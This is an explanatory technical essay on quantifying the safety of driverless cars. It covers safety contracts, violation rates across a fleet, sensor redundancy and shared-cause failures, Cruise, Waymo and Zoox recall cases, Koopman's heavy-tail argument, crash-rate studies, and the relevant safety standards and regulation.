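**Contracts.** Cheng and colleagues proposed specifying what road users may do instead of predicting it. Suppose the vehicle ahead may brake at no more than 8 m/s², and the car itself brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second. At 25 m/s, the car needs

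25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 6) − 25²/(2 × 8) = 25.5 m

to avoid a collision. No probability appears in this calculation, so no tail of driver behaviour has to be estimated. The margin for the distance estimate still has to be added, and the guarantee ends when someone breaks the contract. Its value therefore depends on how often people do so, which is another rare event to measure.

### From a target to a frequency

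The table converts targets for each ten-second plan into frequencies. The last column assumes 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's US fleet in November 2026, each driving 12 hours a day.

| δ per ten seconds | Driving time between violations for one car | Violations in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 19,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 278 hours | 194 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 27,800 hours | 2 a day |
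| 1 in 100 million | 278,000 hours | 1 every 5 days |

A violation may not lead to a collision, because the vehicle that leaves its predicted region may move away from the car, or a later plan may correct the mistake. Crash rates are therefore a useful comparison. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, counts 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or one every 780,000 miles. If the cars averaged 25 mph, they had about nine such crashes in every 100 million ten-second periods, whoever caused them.

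Safeguards such as braking, replanning and other drivers' reactions prevent most prediction errors from becoming crashes. A complete car can therefore reach a crash rate near 1 in 10 million, even though the recent studies of trajectory bounds test only values of δ from 5% to 20%.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy allows each part of a system to have a looser reliability target, as the earlier example of two distance sensors showed. If three sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases.

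This calculation assumes that one correct sensor is enough, so the car must brake whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, even if it is a false alarm. If each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 frames and there are ten frames a second, the car brakes needlessly about every 33 seconds. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms to about 3 in a million frames, but raises missed obstacles to the same rate.

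The car can use the median of three distance estimates. The median overestimates the gap only if at least two sensors do, so the tail index doubles if their errors are independent. For Student-t errors with ν = 3, the margin at a δ of one in a million falls from 30 m to 3.6 m. No other method described here reduces the margin so much without assuming a lighter tail, but the reduction depends completely on the errors being independent.

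Even a rare shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of using three sensors. Let c be the probability that something makes all three fail together. The probability that all three miss an obstacle is then about c + 10⁻⁹. If 1% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, c is 10⁻⁵, and the combination fails 10,000 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. To stay within twice the target, at most one in a million of each sensor's failures can have a shared cause.

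Bad weather can make sensors more likely to miss the same obstacle, even without a single fault that affects them all. Suppose 10% of driving is in fog, and each of three sensors misses 0.91% of obstacles in fog and 0.01% in clear weather, which averages 1 in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, all three miss about 75 obstacles in a billion, compared with 1 in a billion if their failures were independent overall.

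Engineers can test whether two sensors fail independently by counting how often they fail together. In a million independent trials, two independent sensors that each fail once in 1,000 should fail together about once. If 1% of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both, they should fail together about 11 times. At one independent trial every ten seconds, this test takes about 116 days of driving. It can reveal a large shared cause but not one responsible for a millionth of the failures, so engineers have to justify the last few orders of magnitude of the claimed joint failure rate from how the sensors work. Radar and cameras have different weaknesses, but they share a point of failure if the same software merges their data or the same prediction model uses both.

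Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) gives an example of two systems covering the same danger. The software in a stationary Zoox car may lose track of a person lying right beside it, and the car may then drive off. A separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, which helps if the car hit the person but not if the person fell without touching it.

Repeated estimates provide weak redundancy. Suppose the software follows the wrong vehicle in 1 frame in 1,000, and the mistake continues into the next frame with probability 0.9. If frames were independent, two successive errors would occur about once in a million frames. Here they occur about 900 times in a million, and ten in a row about 390 times. At 10 frames per second, a mistake begins about every 17 minutes and lasts one second on average, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 25 m. Requiring several frames to agree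 removes isolated errors but leaves most of the mistakes in this example.

### Prediction failures on the road

Recall filings describe what happens when such errors get past every safeguard. In March 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit the back of a San Francisco bus with a joint in the middle. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the error step by step:

1. The software detected the front and rear sections of the bus as it left a stop.
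2. The rear section then hid the front section from view.
3. The bus slowed down, but the software predicted that the hidden front would keep moving and that the rear would follow it.
4. The car began to brake too late.

The error was unlike sensor noise. The car's sensors could detect the rear of the bus, so a more precise distance sensor alone would not have corrected the prediction. The error also lasted for many frames, because each new prediction relied on the same hidden section of the bus. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days and reported no other collisions from this cause.

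In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it extended into the next lane, and the cars' software mispredicted the pickup's movement. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) calls such an encounter "exceptionally rare". Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

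The second collision suggests that the errors were not independent, because two independent errors this rare would almost never occur within minutes of each other. Encountering this truck was the rare event, and the error was then evidently likely for every car with the same software. A fleet of identical cars therefore accumulates experience quickly but offers no redundancy, and two collisions with the same truck count as closer to one independent observation than two.

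The tow truck was also travelling straight in a turning lane, so a contract that required road users to keep to the proper lanes would have failed.

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas that had crept out of a driveway and stopped. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would continue into the lane. The prediction error was large and the stated uncertainty small. The car could plausibly have continued or stopped, and a robotaxi planning for both would have slowed down. A wider distribution around the single prediction might not have helped unless it covered the place where the other car stopped.

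Zoox found that the fault led to a collision only above 40 mph. It first resumed driverless service on slower roads, where the lower speed provided protection that the model's own uncertainty had failed to provide. It installed new software within nine days.

These cases show that large prediction errors happen, have identifiable causes and can persist or recur. They cannot show that the errors are heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because none of the three filings gives the errors in metres, the stated uncertainties or the number of similar encounters that ended well. The filings are also a selected sample of the extreme tail, since companies file recalls because something went wrong.

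The 2026 cases have less to do with regression. In April, a Waymo car detected deep water on a road and slowed but did not stop, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo responded by keeping its cars out of places and weather with a high risk of flooding. In July, Zoox disclosed in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect heavy smoke near emergency scenes. A bound on distance error would have prevented neither problem, because the first concerned a decision and the second a failure to recognise a hazard.

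### Koopman's argument about test-and-fix development

The usual response to such failures is to find and correct the cause, then continue driving. Koopman's 2018 talk gives two numerical examples of when this works. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem found.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
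|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen during testing | nearly all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing | far higher | 1.01 million |

The developer sees about 1,000 surprises in either case. In the first, the same 100 problems keep recurring, and fixing them makes the car almost free of surprises. In the second, nearly every surprise comes from a different problem. Fixing all of these problems removes 1% of the risk, and fixing those found in another billion miles would remove about another 1%.

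"Heavy tail" here refers to the number of rare kinds of situation, not to the sizes of errors. The two are related if each kind of situation produces its own large error, as the articulated bus and the towed pickup did. Fixing the error for one kind of situation then removes one source of exceedances but hardly changes the overall exceedance probability.

A developer can estimate which case applies by using Good–Turing estimation. This method divides the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once by the miles driven, which gives the approximate rate of surprises of kinds not yet seen. In the second example, about 990 kinds appear exactly once in a billion miles, which gives one surprise of a new kind every 1.01 million miles. In the first example, probably no kind would appear exactly once. The estimate depends on how the developer groups situations, because all closed lanes could count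 as one kind, or each arrangement of cones could count as its own.

Koopman presented the heavy tail in 2018 as a possibility and did not measure it. The examples also assume that fixing one kind of problem does nothing for the others. A model trained on one unusual towed vehicle may do better with other unusual trailers, in which case testing would remove more than 1% of the risk.

However, recent cases suggest that not every fix works, contrary to Koopman's assumption. In the first, Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with flashing lights and then drive on too early, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that an Austin school district counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates.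 In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with closed motorway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones in April and May 2026, seven of them on one day. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed motorway driving on 25 June. Rivers (2026) counts 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, none of which caused a collision or injury. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from motorways nationwide. Waymo still had no final remedy at the end of November.

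These counts show that a known kind of failure can return after a fix. They are not enough to tell whether the fix reduced the failure rate, because the motorway mileage before and after it is missing. Recurring failures are a different obstacle from an endless supply of new kinds of failure, and they would limit test-and-fix development even in Koopman's favourable example.

### What driverless mileage shows

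The main reply to Koopman is that driverless cars already crash less than people do. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The analysis also found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

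*Rise of the machines*, an independent study by the IIHS, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. The study used crash descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's rate of crashes that met this standard was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the difference ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

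The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study period, so the result cannot support claims about motorway driving, where the later problems occurred. The cars also often drove empty, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt.

The evidence is strong for ordinary and moderately rare crashes but weaker for the rarest. Koopman's talk gives the example of one critical accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing a lower rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles if no such accident happens, and more if one does. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The software changes during those miles, so the total covers many versions of the car.

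A car can also have a low crash rate despite a heavy tail of surprises. Koopman's argument implies a limit on how much a developer can improve a car by fixing what goes wrong, but it doesn't imply a minimum crash rate. If most surprises are harmless, or other safeguards prevent crashes, a car can be much safer than a human driver and still meet a new kind of surprise every million miles.

A crash rate can also be low overall but high for one group of people, just as an error bound can hold on average but fail in fog. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that every victim is a child on a crossing outside a school.

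### What standards and regulators require

The main safety standards describe acceptable risk in words. Koopman and Widen compare three of them. ISO 26262 (2018) defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and focuses on malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A distance estimator that works as designed but is occasionally wrong by 20 m has not malfunctioned in this sense.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers that case. It deals with hazards that arise from an incomplete specification or the limits of the technology. The circumstances that set off these hazards are called triggering conditions, and could include fog or an articulated bus. Developers are to reduce the unknown dangerous scenarios until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen note that the standard assumes developers can do this well enough before the car goes into use, which they could not do in Koopman's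 second example.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in a given environment. Its definition of acceptable risk applies to the whole vehicle, and it strongly recommends adding up the risks from all sources. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this, so many individually tolerable hazards could add up to a large risk. Adding up the risks is especially important if they come from 100,000 rare situations, each of which would look negligible alone.

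ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach of the first two standards to AI components and covers hazards from inadequate outputs. The safety analysis of the distance estimator therefore explicitly includes large errors.

None of the definitions that Koopman and Widen quote specifies a value of δ or a method for bounding errors. A manufacturer can choose its own target but has to justify it. A safety case that relied on "3σ" would need evidence that the errors follow a normal distribution out to three standard deviations. If it relied on redundancy, it would also need evidence that the redundant systems' errors don't share causes.

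Regulators mostly judge the behaviour of the finished vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It is hard to decide which rare errors were foreseeable, because developers can expect some unusual cases without being able to predict a specific one, such as a towed pickup.

In the United States, NHTSA enforces specific vehicle standards and orders or negotiates recalls for defects that pose an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen observe that the agency looks for a pattern of incidents with a common feature and has not historically weighed a vehicle's total risk. This approach suits a fault such as Zoox's prediction error above 40 mph, but works much less well for a heavy tail of unrelated surprises, because each may happen only once.
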